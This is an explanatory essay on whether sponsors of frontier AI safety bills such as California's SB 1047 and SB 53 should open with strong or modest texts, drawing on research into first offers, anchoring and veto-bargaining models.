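# Opening positions in bargaining over AI safety bills

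## What counts as a strong or a modest opening

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that requires the companies building the most capable AI systems to take precautions against large-scale harm. Legislators in several American states, the US Congress and the European Union have written or tried to write such laws. A bill's opening position is what its first public text asks for. A strong opening might make companies liable for damage or forbid them to release a dangerous model. A modest one might only require them to publish their safety plans.

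Two predictions about that choice conflict. The first is that a strong opening preserves more demands after amendment. Legislators and lobbyists will cut something from any bill, so a sponsor who starts with eight demands may finish with four, while one who starts with three may finish with one. Experiments on price bargaining make this somewhat plausible, because the final price tends to be closer to the first figure named, an effect called anchoring. The second prediction is that a strong opening creates opposition that a modest one would not. Companies that would have accepted a reporting duty hire lobbyists to fight a liability rule, and the lobbyists keep fighting the bill after the liability rule is gone. The bill then ends in impasse (defeat, withdrawal or a veto that nobody reverses), and the status quo, meaning existing law, continues.

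The best-known case is California's SB 1047, a strong bill that legislators amended and passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Late in the legislative process, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly. They acknowledged that the bill had changed a great deal but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The letter fits the second prediction, but people who dislike the whole idea of a bill might have written much the same about a mild first draft.

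Modest bills also meet opposition. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 21 organisations as opposed to SB 1047, or opposed unless it was amended. A year later, the same committee (2025) listed nine against SB 53, a much narrower successor, and several organisations appear on both lists. The comparison is loose because the counts come from different stages of the process. Still, the second prediction is credible only in the weaker form that a modest text meets less opposition, or opposition that concessions can more easily satisfy.

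### Frontier models and who has to comply

The bills cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. This definition works for existing models, but a company cannot know how a model will score before training it. A law that imposes duties before training therefore needs a test that the company can apply at that stage.

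Most legislators have therefore used computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 sets the line at 10^26 operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25. The main reason for using such a threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is that it's an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. It also limits the burden to a few companies, because only they can afford training runs of that size, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

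A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the frontier would pass a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing model in about twenty months. The same paper notes that regulators rely on figures the companies report themselves. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add that compute is a weak proxy for risk because it ignores how people distribute and use a model. They would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter.

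Cost and revenue tests address a different concern, that the law will cover small firms. SB 1047's threshold was originally based only on computing power. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) explains that the bill's drafters later added a training cost of more than $100 million because computing gets cheaper, and a start-up might one day reach the operations threshold on a small budget. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues caution against measures of company size, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as a small company with a very influential model. Trade groups later quoted that passage in their objections to SB 53.

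So coverage is also open to bargaining. A sponsor can pair harsh duties with a high threshold, which leaves only a handful of companies with a direct reason to fight the bill. Others may still oppose it, though. Brookings found that the most widespread false claim about SB 1047 was that it applied directly to start-ups, small businesses and academics.

### Where a bill can change

Until a member of an American legislature introduces a bill, that member and any allied groups control every word of it. The bill then goes to one or more committees, small groups of members who handle a particular subject. Companies and advocates send letters to the committees, and the chair or a few undecided members can demand changes in exchange for their votes. Many of the changes are trivial. For instance, the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded the author's agreement to delete a leftover phrase from SB 1047's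 definitions. Other changes are substantial, and some make the bill stricter. The Assembly committee that took up SB 1047 in June 2024 proposed to make optional audits compulsory and to turn a duty to "refrain" from dangerous releases into an outright ban. A bill can therefore become stronger than its opening text, which both predictions tend to leave out.

After committee, a bill goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. Leaders decide when to hold the vote, members can propose amendments, and a sponsor who is short of votes has to find more. The second chamber repeats the process with its own committees and leaders. If it changes the text, the first chamber must agree to the changes or negotiate. SB 53 followed the usual path. According to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a senator introduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it in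 May and the Assembly passed it in September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate then accepted the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8.

Last, the governor or president signs or vetoes the bill. An executive generally cannot edit a policy bill, but the threat of a veto lets the executive's staff influence the drafting well before the bill arrives. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the EU, the Commission drafts the law, the Parliament and the Council of national governments each settle a position, and the three then negotiate a common text. No single official can veto the result.

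### Eight provisions

Eight provisions account for most of what sponsors of frontier AI bills ask for and most of what opponents fight. Nearly all of these provisions refer to catastrophic harm, the large-scale death, injury or damage that triggers the duties. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and a damage threshold of $500 million.

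A ban on unsafe release prohibits developers from releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk of such harm. It can block the release of a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train, and opponents resist it because there is no settled way to show that a general-purpose model is safe. Brookings reports that Caltech researchers who opposed SB 1047 described proof of safety as "virtually impossible", although the bill then required "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty.

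Liability makes a developer pay for damage that its model causes, and enforcement before harm lets the state sue over inadequate precautions even if no harm has occurred. Either one lets a court judge a company's engineering choices. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, objected that developers would have to foresee and block every conceivable misuse, even by outsiders who had broken a model's safeguards.

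A shutdown duty, which press reports call a "kill switch", requires a developer to be able to halt a model and any copies the developer controls. The developer has to build and maintain that ability. The strongest resistance came from supporters of open models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. Audits cost money, take staff time and require access to confidential systems. Bommasani and colleagues favour outside assessment for its independence and range of expertise, but critics of their draft replied that the field is immature and has no agreed standards to audit against.

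A new regulator is an office with its own authority over frontier developers. Developers have to submit filings and pay fees, and the regulator may later tighten its rules without another legislative vote. CalChamber (2024) complained that the agency proposed in SB 1047 had a vague remit and that its safety tests could conflict with federal rules.

Incident-reporting deadlines set how long a developer has to tell the authorities about a serious safety failure. The developer must monitor for incidents and report them before it fully understands them. Three trade groups told the Assembly committee that even fifteen days might be too short to establish the facts.

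The size of the penalties matters to a developer because it determines how much a violation could cost and how strong the incentive is to comply with every other duty in the bill. The same trade groups protested that SB 53's maximum fine could fall on a "possible paperwork error", and asked for at least sixty days to correct a violation before any fine.

Whistleblower protection forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers. Companies have to run reporting channels and give up some control over confidential information. The trade groups argued that California law already protected these employees, and that researchers doing cutting-edge work will disagree in good faith about what counts as a danger.

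Each of the eight has stronger and more modest versions. The table's strong column follows SB 1047 with the amendments the Assembly committee proposed in June 2024, and the modest column follows SB 53 as enacted.

| Provision | Strong version | Modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on unsafe release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None; the developer publishes how it reviews risk before release |
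| Liability or enforcement before harm | Penalties for inadequate precautions, before any damage | Penalties for missing or false documents, unreported incidents, or breaches of the developer's own published framework |
| Shutdown duty | Ability to halt training, the model and copies the developer controls | None |
| Independent audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | The developer states how far outside evaluators took part |
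| New regulator | A new board and division, able to reset the compute threshold | Existing agencies receive reports and advise the legislature |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's development cost (excluding labour), then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees generally | Employees who assess or manage safety risks |

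The gap in penalties is larger than it looks. For a model at SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million, the strong version allows a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

### Two measures of outcome

A sponsor can fail by getting no law, or by getting a law with little in it. Judging an opening therefore requires knowing whether a law passed, how many of the eight provisions survived in it, and in what form. If we look only at whether a law passed, sponsors who ask for almost nothing will seem the most successful. Comparing provisions only across enacted laws makes strong openings look better than they are, because this leaves out the bills that failed.

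In an invented example, legislators introduce ten strong bills and ten modest ones. Three of the strong bills pass, with an average of five provisions each, and eight of the modest ones pass, with an average of three. If failed bills count as zero, the strong bills average 1.5 provisions and the modest ones 2.4. Someone who looked only at the bills that passed would compare five provisions with three and conclude that strong openings work better. In general, a bill's expected strength is its chance of passage multiplied by the strength of the law that results. With these figures, strong bills would need to pass 48 per cent of the time to match the modest ones.

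This arithmetic simplifies real bargaining. Provisions differ in value, and Brookings judged that removing enforcement before harm mattered more than any other amendment to SB 1047. A defeated bill can also have some value. Newsom's veto led to the expert study that SB 53's author then drew on, though a defeat can also harden opponents against the next attempt. Finally, sponsors are more likely to try a strong text where they already have friendly majorities, so a high success rate for strong bills might reflect the legislature more than the opening.

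### Sincere and padded openings

Two sponsors can introduce the same strong text for different reasons. One wants every provision to become law and loses something if any are bargained away. The other has padded the bill with provisions to trade away later. The difference matters because the first prediction is often used to argue for padding, in which a sponsor asks for more than they want and lets the other side bargain them down to what they do want.

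Outsiders can rarely tell a strong opening from a modest one by reading the bill's text. A sponsor who drops a provision early, under little pressure and with nothing in return, probably never valued it much. Dropping a provision late to save the bill is not evidence of how much the sponsor valued it.

Padding a bill also carries risks that have no close parallel in haggling over a price. Opponents organise against the whole text, including provisions the sponsor plans to trade away. SB 1047 at one stage required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, and critics told software developers that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Legislators replaced the clause with ordinary civil liability, which Brookings thought might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare. Nobody has shown that the clause was padding, but it would have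 been a poor choice for that purpose, because it provoked strong opposition and added very little protection. A committee that likes a padded provision may also keep it or even strengthen it, leaving the sponsor to defend a provision they never wanted.

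## What research on first offers has found

The argument for padding a bill draws on research on price negotiation. Since the 1960s, psychologists and business-school researchers have run experiments in which volunteers haggle over an imaginary car or factory, and more recently they have studied millions of real sales on eBay. A more ambitious first offer tends to get a better price if the two sides agree, but it makes agreement less likely. Which effect matters more for a bill's sponsor depends partly on why each one occurs.

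### Why a first offer moves the price

Psychologists first demonstrated anchoring with numbers that had nothing to do with bargaining. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe how Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants judged whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the share. People who saw 10 typically guessed 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 typically guessed 45 per cent.

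The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the number, moves towards more plausible values, and stops at the first one that seems reasonable, because going further takes effort. Suppose a buyer thinks a car could be worth from $6,000 to $8,000. If the seller asks for $10,000, the buyer works down and stops near $8,000. If the seller had asked for $5,000, the buyer would have worked up and stopped near $6,000.

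Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that the number changes what people think about. When the buyer hears $10,000, they briefly consider whether the car could be worth that much and look for reasons, such as its low mileage or expensive interior. The buyer rejects the figure, but the reasons stay in mind and raise the next estimate. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment that supports this account over a simpler one in which any large number pushes estimates up. Researchers asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The question affected estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width, so what the number referred to mattered as well as its size.

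A high demand can also signal power. This explanation, unlike the previous two, requires the buyer to think about the seller. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, note that recipients may infer that someone who asks for a lot has other options and doesn't need this deal. They then concede more, even if their view of the car hasn't changed. A legislator who introduces a severe bill might similarly convince companies that she has the votes for it.

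Bargainers also follow a convention of splitting the difference. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined offers in seven real-world settings, including used-car sales, insurance claims and rickshaw rides, and found that bargainers favour offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If a seller asks for $100 and the buyer offers $60, the midpoint is $80. Asking for $120 would have raised it to $90. A higher demand can therefore benefit the seller even if neither side makes an error of judgement, although the buyer can cancel the gain by making a lower counter-offer.

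### Why a first offer can end the bargaining

An ambitious offer can also anger the recipient, who may decide that the other side is unreasonable or unpleasant to deal with and walk away from terms that would have been better than no agreement. In two experiments reported in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) found that extreme first offers offended people and led them to walk away. Negotiators with little power and those with a lot took similar offence, but it was the weaker ones who left.

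Some recipients may walk away because they infer from an extreme demand that no terms would be acceptable to both sides, even if the demand doesn't offend them. Concessions might quickly correct that impression if it is wrong, but they seem less likely to win back someone who has concluded that the other side is acting in bad faith.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of results from separate studies. They express each result as Hedges' g, so that experiments on car prices and experiments on factory prices share a scale. It is

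g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average outcomes of the two groups, s is their pooled standard deviation (a measure of how much outcomes vary within the groups), and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. If car prices have a standard deviation of $1,000 within each group, a g of 1.14 means that sellers who opened ambitiously got about $1,140 more on average than sellers who opened moderately. In the table, a positive g is good for the person who made the offer.

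| Comparison | Number of effects | g | g after correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious or moderate first offer: value of the agreement | 187 | 1.14 | 0.32 or 0.56, depending on the method |
| Ambitious or moderate first offer: chance of a deal | 13 | −0.42 | No bias found |
| Ambitious or moderate first offer: recipient's satisfaction | 41 | −0.40 | −0.34 by one method; the others found no bias |
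| Moving first or second: value of the agreement | 80 | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Correlation between size of first offer and value of the agreement | 53 | 1.56 | 0.82 or 1.44, depending on the method |

The figure of 1.14 is very large by the standards of psychology, but it depends on how far apart the experimenters set the ambitious and moderate offers. Petrowsky and colleagues calculate that each extra percentage point between the two adds about 0.045 to g, so an offer 10 per cent higher than the moderate one would produce a g of about 0.45. A sponsor therefore can't assume that an ambitious first offer will generally have an effect of 1.14.

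Publication bias can also make an average of published results too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. Petrowsky and colleagues checked the comparison between ambitious and moderate offers with seven methods and found signs of bias with four. Two of these gave corrected estimates, one of 0.32 and one of 0.56 with a margin of error that includes zero. Some benefit probably remains, since the team also found one in its own preregistered experiments, but it may be less than half the headline figure.

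No method found bias in the estimate for impasses, but it comes from only 13 effects in seven studies, all of them on bargaining over a single issue. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.73 to −0.11, so the harm could be anywhere from slight to substantial. The evidence is scarce partly because researchers have often dropped failed negotiations from their data and averaged the price over completed deals. This makes ambitious offers look better than they are, just as comparing only enacted laws does for strong bills.

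The 1.14 figure describes how good the deals are and the 0.42 figure describes how often they happen, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether an ambitious first offer is worthwhile. That also depends on how much the negotiator would lose from an impasse. A buyer who can find an identical car down the road loses little, while someone selling a factory with only one possible buyer may lose a lot.

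The third drawback, dissatisfied recipients, matters most to people who will negotiate with each other again. Almost all the studies were unable to capture this, because 357 of the 374 effects came from one-off encounters. One exception is research by Maaravi and colleagues, summarised in *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*. Negotiators who learned to move first and open with an extreme offer left their counterparts less satisfied and less willing to deal with them in future. In simulated markets they also earned less overall, because their negotiations took longer and failed more often. Legislators and lobbyists typically meet again in the next session, so this research may fit their situation better than studies of single sales do.

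Orr and Guthrie's earlier meta-analysis is smaller, with 19 outcomes from 16 articles, but they considered who was negotiating. They found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening offer and the final result. They interpret this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer goes with about fifty cents more in the final price, but that follows only if opening offers and final prices vary by similar amounts. A safer reading is that opening offers account for about a quarter of the variation in results.

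The correlation fell to 0.38 when the recipient knew something about the other side's position, such as its costs or alternatives, and to 0.37 among people with relevant professional experience. It was 0.54 among people who knew little besides the opening number. These groups are small and their margins of error overlap. Still, the lobbyists and committee staff who bargain over a bill are experienced and usually well informed, so a strong first draft probably influences them less than a strong first offer influences students haggling over a car.

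### When there are several issues to settle

A bill contains many provisions, but most of the research concerns negotiations over a single price. Petrowsky and colleagues found that first offers had smaller effects on the value of the agreement when there were more issues to negotiate. Across all their measures of value, the effect size (g) averaged 1.17 for one issue, 0.35 for two, and 0.71 for three or more. The decline isn't steady, and the figure for two issues comes from only five studies.

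In two later experiments, 2,121 people each played a buyer and received an opening offer from a scripted seller. In the first experiment, 1,052 people negotiated only the price of a pharmaceutical plant. They could pay at most $25 million, and the seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. In the second, 1,069 people negotiated the sale of a café, which involved several issues that could be traded off against each other. Buyers predicted how likely the talks were to fail, rated the relationship, and then made up to four counter-offers.

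Higher openings produced higher counter-offers in both experiments. They also made buyers expect failure more often and think worse of the relationship. For each step up in the seller's opening, buyers' final counter-offers rose by 0.50 standard deviations when price was the only issue and by 0.38 when there were several issues. The predicted chance of a deal fell by 0.40 standard deviations with price alone and by 0.34 with several issues, and the difference between those two declines is small enough to be due to chance.

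The benefit of a high opening therefore shrank clearly in the more complicated negotiation, while the harm may not have shrunk at all, which is discouraging for sponsors who pad their bills. But the two experiments differed in more than the number of issues. And because the scripted seller never made a concession, the experiments measured only how people react to a high opening. A real sponsor could give something up and repair the relationship.

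The experiments also tested the explanations against one another. Participants answered questions about, among other things, how angry they were, how powerful the seller seemed and whether the offer had made them think of the plant's good points. Anger best predicted whether buyers expected a deal. It accounted for 42 per cent of the variation that the measured mechanisms could explain when price was the only issue, and 52 per cent when there were several issues. In the multi-issue experiment, the seller's perceived unpleasantness was the second-best predictor among the mechanisms. Perceived power accounted for 44 per cent of the explained variation in final counter-offers in the single-issue experiment, but only 12 per cent in the multi-issue one.

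The two classic explanations of anchoring received less support. Buyers who faced higher openings reported thinking less about the plant's good points, whereas selective accessibility implies they should have thought about them more. They were also less inclined to say they had adjusted too little. According to the paper's abstract, selective accessibility drove the effect on counter-offers, but the detailed results don't fit that claim well. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that very high demands annoyed buyers too much for them to focus on the plant's merits. They also point out that people may adjust too little without noticing, which a questionnaire would miss. Participants answered these questions after bargaining, so their answers might partly be explanations they came up with afterwards.

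The finding that has held up best is that people concede to a counterpart who seems powerful and expect no deal with one who makes them angry. This suggests that a sponsor's strong text would work better with visible support, because without it companies would have as much reason to be angry but less reason to concede.

### Millions of offers on eBay

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examines bargaining on eBay, where sellers lose a sale if a negotiation fails, whereas laboratory volunteers lose little. Under the site's Best Offer system, a seller lists an item at a fixed price and a buyer can propose a lower one. The seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer, and the two can continue for up to three rounds. The paper covers 88 million such listings, more than 25 million of which led to back-and-forth bargaining.

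Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, used 26 million of these negotiations to study how low a buyer should start. In completed sales, lower offers went with lower final prices in a straight line, even when the offers were very aggressive. According to *Study reveals ideal first offer in negotiations* (2023), a summary from the business school ESMT Berlin, the risk of impasse fell slightly as offers dropped from 100 to 90 per cent of the asking price, rose steadily from 90 down to 20 per cent, and levelled off below that. Presumably sellers treat all offers below 20 per cent as equally hopeless.

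Schweinsberg and colleagues combined the two effects and put the ideal offer at 80 per cent of the list price, averaged across all products. The figure ranged from 33 to 95 per cent depending on the type of product, demand for it, and how much the buyer minded losing the sale. How much the buyer minded losing the sale matters most for comparison with a bill. A buyer who badly needs the item should open more cautiously than one with the same information who is only browsing. Likewise, a sponsor who would accept almost any law should open more cautiously than one who sees little value in a weak law.

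Round numbers helped too. When the asking price was $100, a buyer's offer of $50 was more likely to succeed than one of $51. This has no obvious exact equivalent in legislation, but it suggests that people respond to whether an offer looks familiar as well as to what it costs them.

These are real transactions, but nobody assigned the offers at random. Buyers may bid low on overpriced items, whose sellers may be more willing to come down. The price results also cover only completed sales, which were less than half of the total. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports an experiment that avoids part of this problem because the researchers made the offers themselves. eBay sellers accepted 43 per cent of their 3,586 offers, countered 39 per cent and refused the rest. Sellers were more likely to accept higher offers, which supports the link between ambitious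 offers and the risk of refusal, though outright refusal was the least common response.

### How counter-offers change the result

The other side can also anchor the negotiation with its counter-offer. *Beyond the First Offer* (Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting, 2023) tested this with 103 pairs of people who bargained over a pharmaceutical plant by exchanging only offers. The researchers set the first offer at a mild, medium or extreme level and let the participants choose the rest. After a mild first offer, each additional €1 million in the counter-offer was associated with about €0.76 million in the final price in the baseline case. After an extreme first offer, the figure was only €0.35 million. An extreme first offer thus weakened the counter-offer's influence on the price, a benefit that studies of first offers alone would miss.

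But the extreme openings didn't get significantly better prices than the medium ones. Both did better than the mild openings, so most of the gain came from moving from mild to medium. Extreme openings also seemed to end in impasse more often, although too few pairs failed to agree for a useful statistical test, and the price analysis left those pairs out. For a sponsor, this is an argument for asking for somewhat more than they expect to get, rather than the most anyone could imagine.

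In a separate experiment with 190 people, Lipp and colleagues studied how people react to counter-offers. Participants named a price for a car and received a counter-offer 5, 20 or 50 per cent away from it. More distant counter-offers drew larger concessions after controlling for the size of the first offer, but they also badly damaged the relationship. Buyers' average impression of the other side fell from 5.2 to 2.6 on a seven-point scale as the gap grew from 5 to 50 per cent. Opponents who answer a moderate bill with a demand to remove nearly everything in it run a similar risk.

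Lipp and colleagues conclude that a counter-offer has less influence than a first offer. The eBay data seem to show the reverse, since sellers name a price first but final prices were closer to the buyer's offer than to the list price. This may be because a seller who switches on Best Offer has invited lower bids, which gives buyers good reason to discount the list price. Similarly, a first draft of a bill that everyone regards as padded may have little influence on what they think the final law should contain.

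Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Counteroffers*, reanalysed the eBay data, treating the buyer's bid as a counter-offer. When a sale took place, a bid lower by ten percentage points of the list price went with a final price about eight points lower. Lower bids were also more likely to end in impasse. To test whether the bids caused the difference, they asked 213 people to imagine selling a bicycle for $160. Those offered $80 expected to settle for $116 on average and put the chance of failure at 59 per cent. Those offered $120 expected $136 and put the chance at 34 per cent.

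The imaginary offers also differed in timing, with some arriving ten minutes after the listing and others two and a half weeks later. Sellers expected late offers to lead to lower prices, but thought an impasse was less likely. A seller who has waited for weeks may suspect that no better buyer is coming. Sponsors near the end of a legislative session could feel similar pressure, although opponents who are happy with the status quo have no reason to.

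### Asking for a large favour and then a small one

In the experiments above, an ambitious offer works by influencing the reply. The "door-in-the-face" strategy instead relies on outright refusal. Someone makes a request so large that the other person will almost certainly decline, then makes the smaller request they wanted all along.

In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked university students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. The students refused. The same person then asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and half agreed. Other students heard only the zoo request, and 17 per cent agreed. The researchers described both requests to a third group but then asked only for the zoo trip, and 25 per cent agreed.

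Cialdini and colleagues explained this as an exchange of concessions. The person asking has given something up, so the other person feels obliged to do the same. In a further experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the second request. This fits their explanation, because if only the contrast between a large and a small request mattered, it shouldn't make a difference who was asking. *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* (Oliver Genschow and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the original experiment in Germany, which found rates of agreement close to those of 1975.

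Orr and Guthrie describe a study in which people considered a final offer of $12,000 to settle a claim about a defective car. Participants were more likely to accept it if the seller had first offered $2,000 rather than $10,000. The low opening offer made the final one look generous, so both contrast and concession could have contributed.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that a sponsor can lose with a strong bill and then win with a milder one, but it is fairly weak. The students had only a few hours of their time at stake, and they received the second request moments after refusing the first. A company that has spent a year fighting a bill has money at stake and a lobbying campaign already under way. For the tactic to work, the company also has to see the new bill as a concession. If the sponsor lost the first bill to a veto, opponents may think the sponsor had no choice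 and they owe nothing in return.

### Weighing a better law against a smaller chance

The choice of opening depends on the bill's chance of passage, the strength of the resulting law, and what happens if the bill fails, since the sponsor may be able to try again. In an invented example, a strong opening gives a 55 per cent chance of a law worth 7 points to the sponsor, and a modest opening gives an 80 per cent chance of a law worth 5. If failure is worth nothing, the modest opening is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.80 × 5 = 4.0 compared with 0.55 × 7 = 3.85 for the strong one.

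Now suppose that a sponsor whose bill fails can make another attempt worth 2 points. The strong opening fails 45 per cent of the time, so this adds 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 and raises its expected value to 4.75. The modest opening fails 20 per cent of the time, so it gains 0.4 and reaches 4.4. The strong opening is now better, even though its chance of passing and the law it would produce are the same as before.

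In general, the expected value of an opening is

E = p × v + (1 − p) × f

where p is the chance that a law passes, v is the value of that law, and f is the value of the sponsor's position after failure. All values are measured against a status quo of zero with no prospect of another attempt. If f is the same for both openings, the strong one is better in this example whenever f is above 0.6.

But f, the value of a failed bill, may well differ between the strong and modest bills, because the defeat of a strong bill can make a second one look reasonable by comparison or harden opponents against it. If a failed modest bill is still worth 2 points, a failed strong bill has to be worth at least 1.22 for the strong opening to be the better choice. A defeat that makes later laws harder to pass could have a negative value.

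The meta-analysis gives a rough idea of how much p might fall. Under a standard conversion, a g of −0.42 means that an ambitious opening cuts the odds of a deal (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by slightly more than half. A modest bill with an 80 per cent chance has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by that amount gives the strong bill a 65 per cent chance and, if failure is again worth nothing, an expected value of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for the modest bill. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the strong bill's chance is 52 per cent and its expected value is only 3.6. The experiments therefore can't settle even this simple example. They also involved two people haggling over a price, whereas a bill needs the agreement of many people who answer to others.

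## How bargaining over a bill differs from bargaining over a price

A legislature eventually has to send the governor a finished text to sign or veto, whereas a seller who has asked too much for a car can keep lowering the price until the buyer agrees.

Political scientists analyse this kind of choice with the agenda-setter model, which Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed for votes on local spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. One side, the setter, has the sole right to make a proposal, and the other side can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal's setter is someone like a school superintendent who wants the biggest budget that voters will approve. Most voters might prefer a medium-sized budget, but they can choose only between the superintendent's figure and whatever the law provides if they refuse. Voters will accept a larger budget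 when that fallback is worse for them.

Oregon's school districts offered a possible test of the model. Each could levy a fallback amount without asking voters, under a formula based on its spending in 1916 plus 6 per cent a year, so two similar districts could have very different fallbacks. If most voters in both wanted to spend more than their district's fallback, the model implies that the district with the lower fallback could end up with the larger budget.

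### The strongest bill a governor will sign

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, apply the same reasoning to presidents, and it works equally well for governors. Suppose that, on a scale of how strictly the law regulates AI developers, existing law is at 0 and the governor most wants 3. The governor compares the bill with existing law and picks whichever is closer to 3. A bill at 5 is two points away and existing law is three points away, so the governor signs. A bill at 6 is as far away as existing law, and the model's tie-breaking rule is that the governor signs. A bill at 7 is four points away, so the governor vetoes it.

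In general, if existing law q is weaker than the governor's preferred law p, the governor will sign any bill from q up to

2p − q

A legislature that wants 10 should therefore send a bill at 6, and one that wants 5 should send 5. In the first case, the law is twice as strong as the governor wanted, because the governor cannot choose 3. Overrides can raise the limit. If the legislator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority wants 4, that legislator prefers any bill up to 8 to the status quo, so the legislature can enact 8 despite a veto.

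The table gives the strongest bill that the governor will sign, without overrides.

| Existing law | Governor most wants 2 | Governor most wants 3 | Governor most wants 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | No stronger bill | 4 | 6 |

When the governor's preference moves by one point, the limit moves by two. A sponsor therefore gains a lot by persuading the governor to want slightly more, and opponents gain just as much by persuading the governor to want slightly less.

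The table also supports an argument against modest bills. If a sponsor accepts a law at 2 this year, the same governor will sign nothing stronger than 4 next year, whereas the limit was 6 when there was no law. The governor has less reason to sign a stronger bill once a modest law has made the status quo tolerable. But experience with that law might also reassure the governor that regulation is workable. If the governor then prefers 4 instead of 3, the limit returns to 6.

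### When the first draft matters

If everyone in this model knows what everyone else wants, the first draft makes no difference. If legislators know that the governor will sign a 6 and veto a 7, they send a 6, whether the bill started at 10 or at 6. There are no vetoes, because legislators don't pass bills they know will be vetoed. As Cameron and McCarty point out, we therefore can't measure a governor's power by counting vetoes. The threat of a veto may keep every bill at 6 even if the governor never vetoes one.

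A governor gains nothing by waiting for a better offer, even if the legislature can try again after a veto. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that the setter, here the legislature, makes the same offer whether there is one round of bargaining or an unlimited number.

An opening can therefore affect the final law only by changing something that the model holds fixed. It might change what each side believes the other will accept, attract the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the bill, or change which groups join the coalition for or against it. If anchoring works on governors, a strong first draft might also make them want a slightly stronger law.

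An opening can also change what happens if the bill fails. Suppose a safety group drafts a ballot measure at 8 and the governor expects voters to approve it. The governor now expects 8 rather than 0 if the bill fails, so a governor who wants 3 would rather sign a bill at 7. The strong opening works only because the group can enact its demand without the governor. Without that alternative, the outcome if a strong bill fails is still 0.

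### Vetoes as a way to bargain

Governors do veto bills, and the usual explanation is that legislators don't know exactly what the governor will accept. Suppose the governor might be a moderate who most wants 3 or a sceptic who most wants 2. Both would sign a bill at 4, but only the moderate would sign one at 6. If the chance of a sceptic is one in four, sending 6 is worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 on average, which is better than the certain 4 from sending 4. If the chance is one in two, sending 6 is worth only 3. The sponsor should send 6 only when the chance of a sceptic is below one in three, and even then the governor will sometimes veto the bill.

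A sponsor can also learn from a veto. If the governor rejects 6, the sponsor may conclude that the governor is a sceptic and return with 4. But a moderate governor who foresees this can veto 6, despite preferring it to the status quo, to build a reputation for toughness and get 4. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

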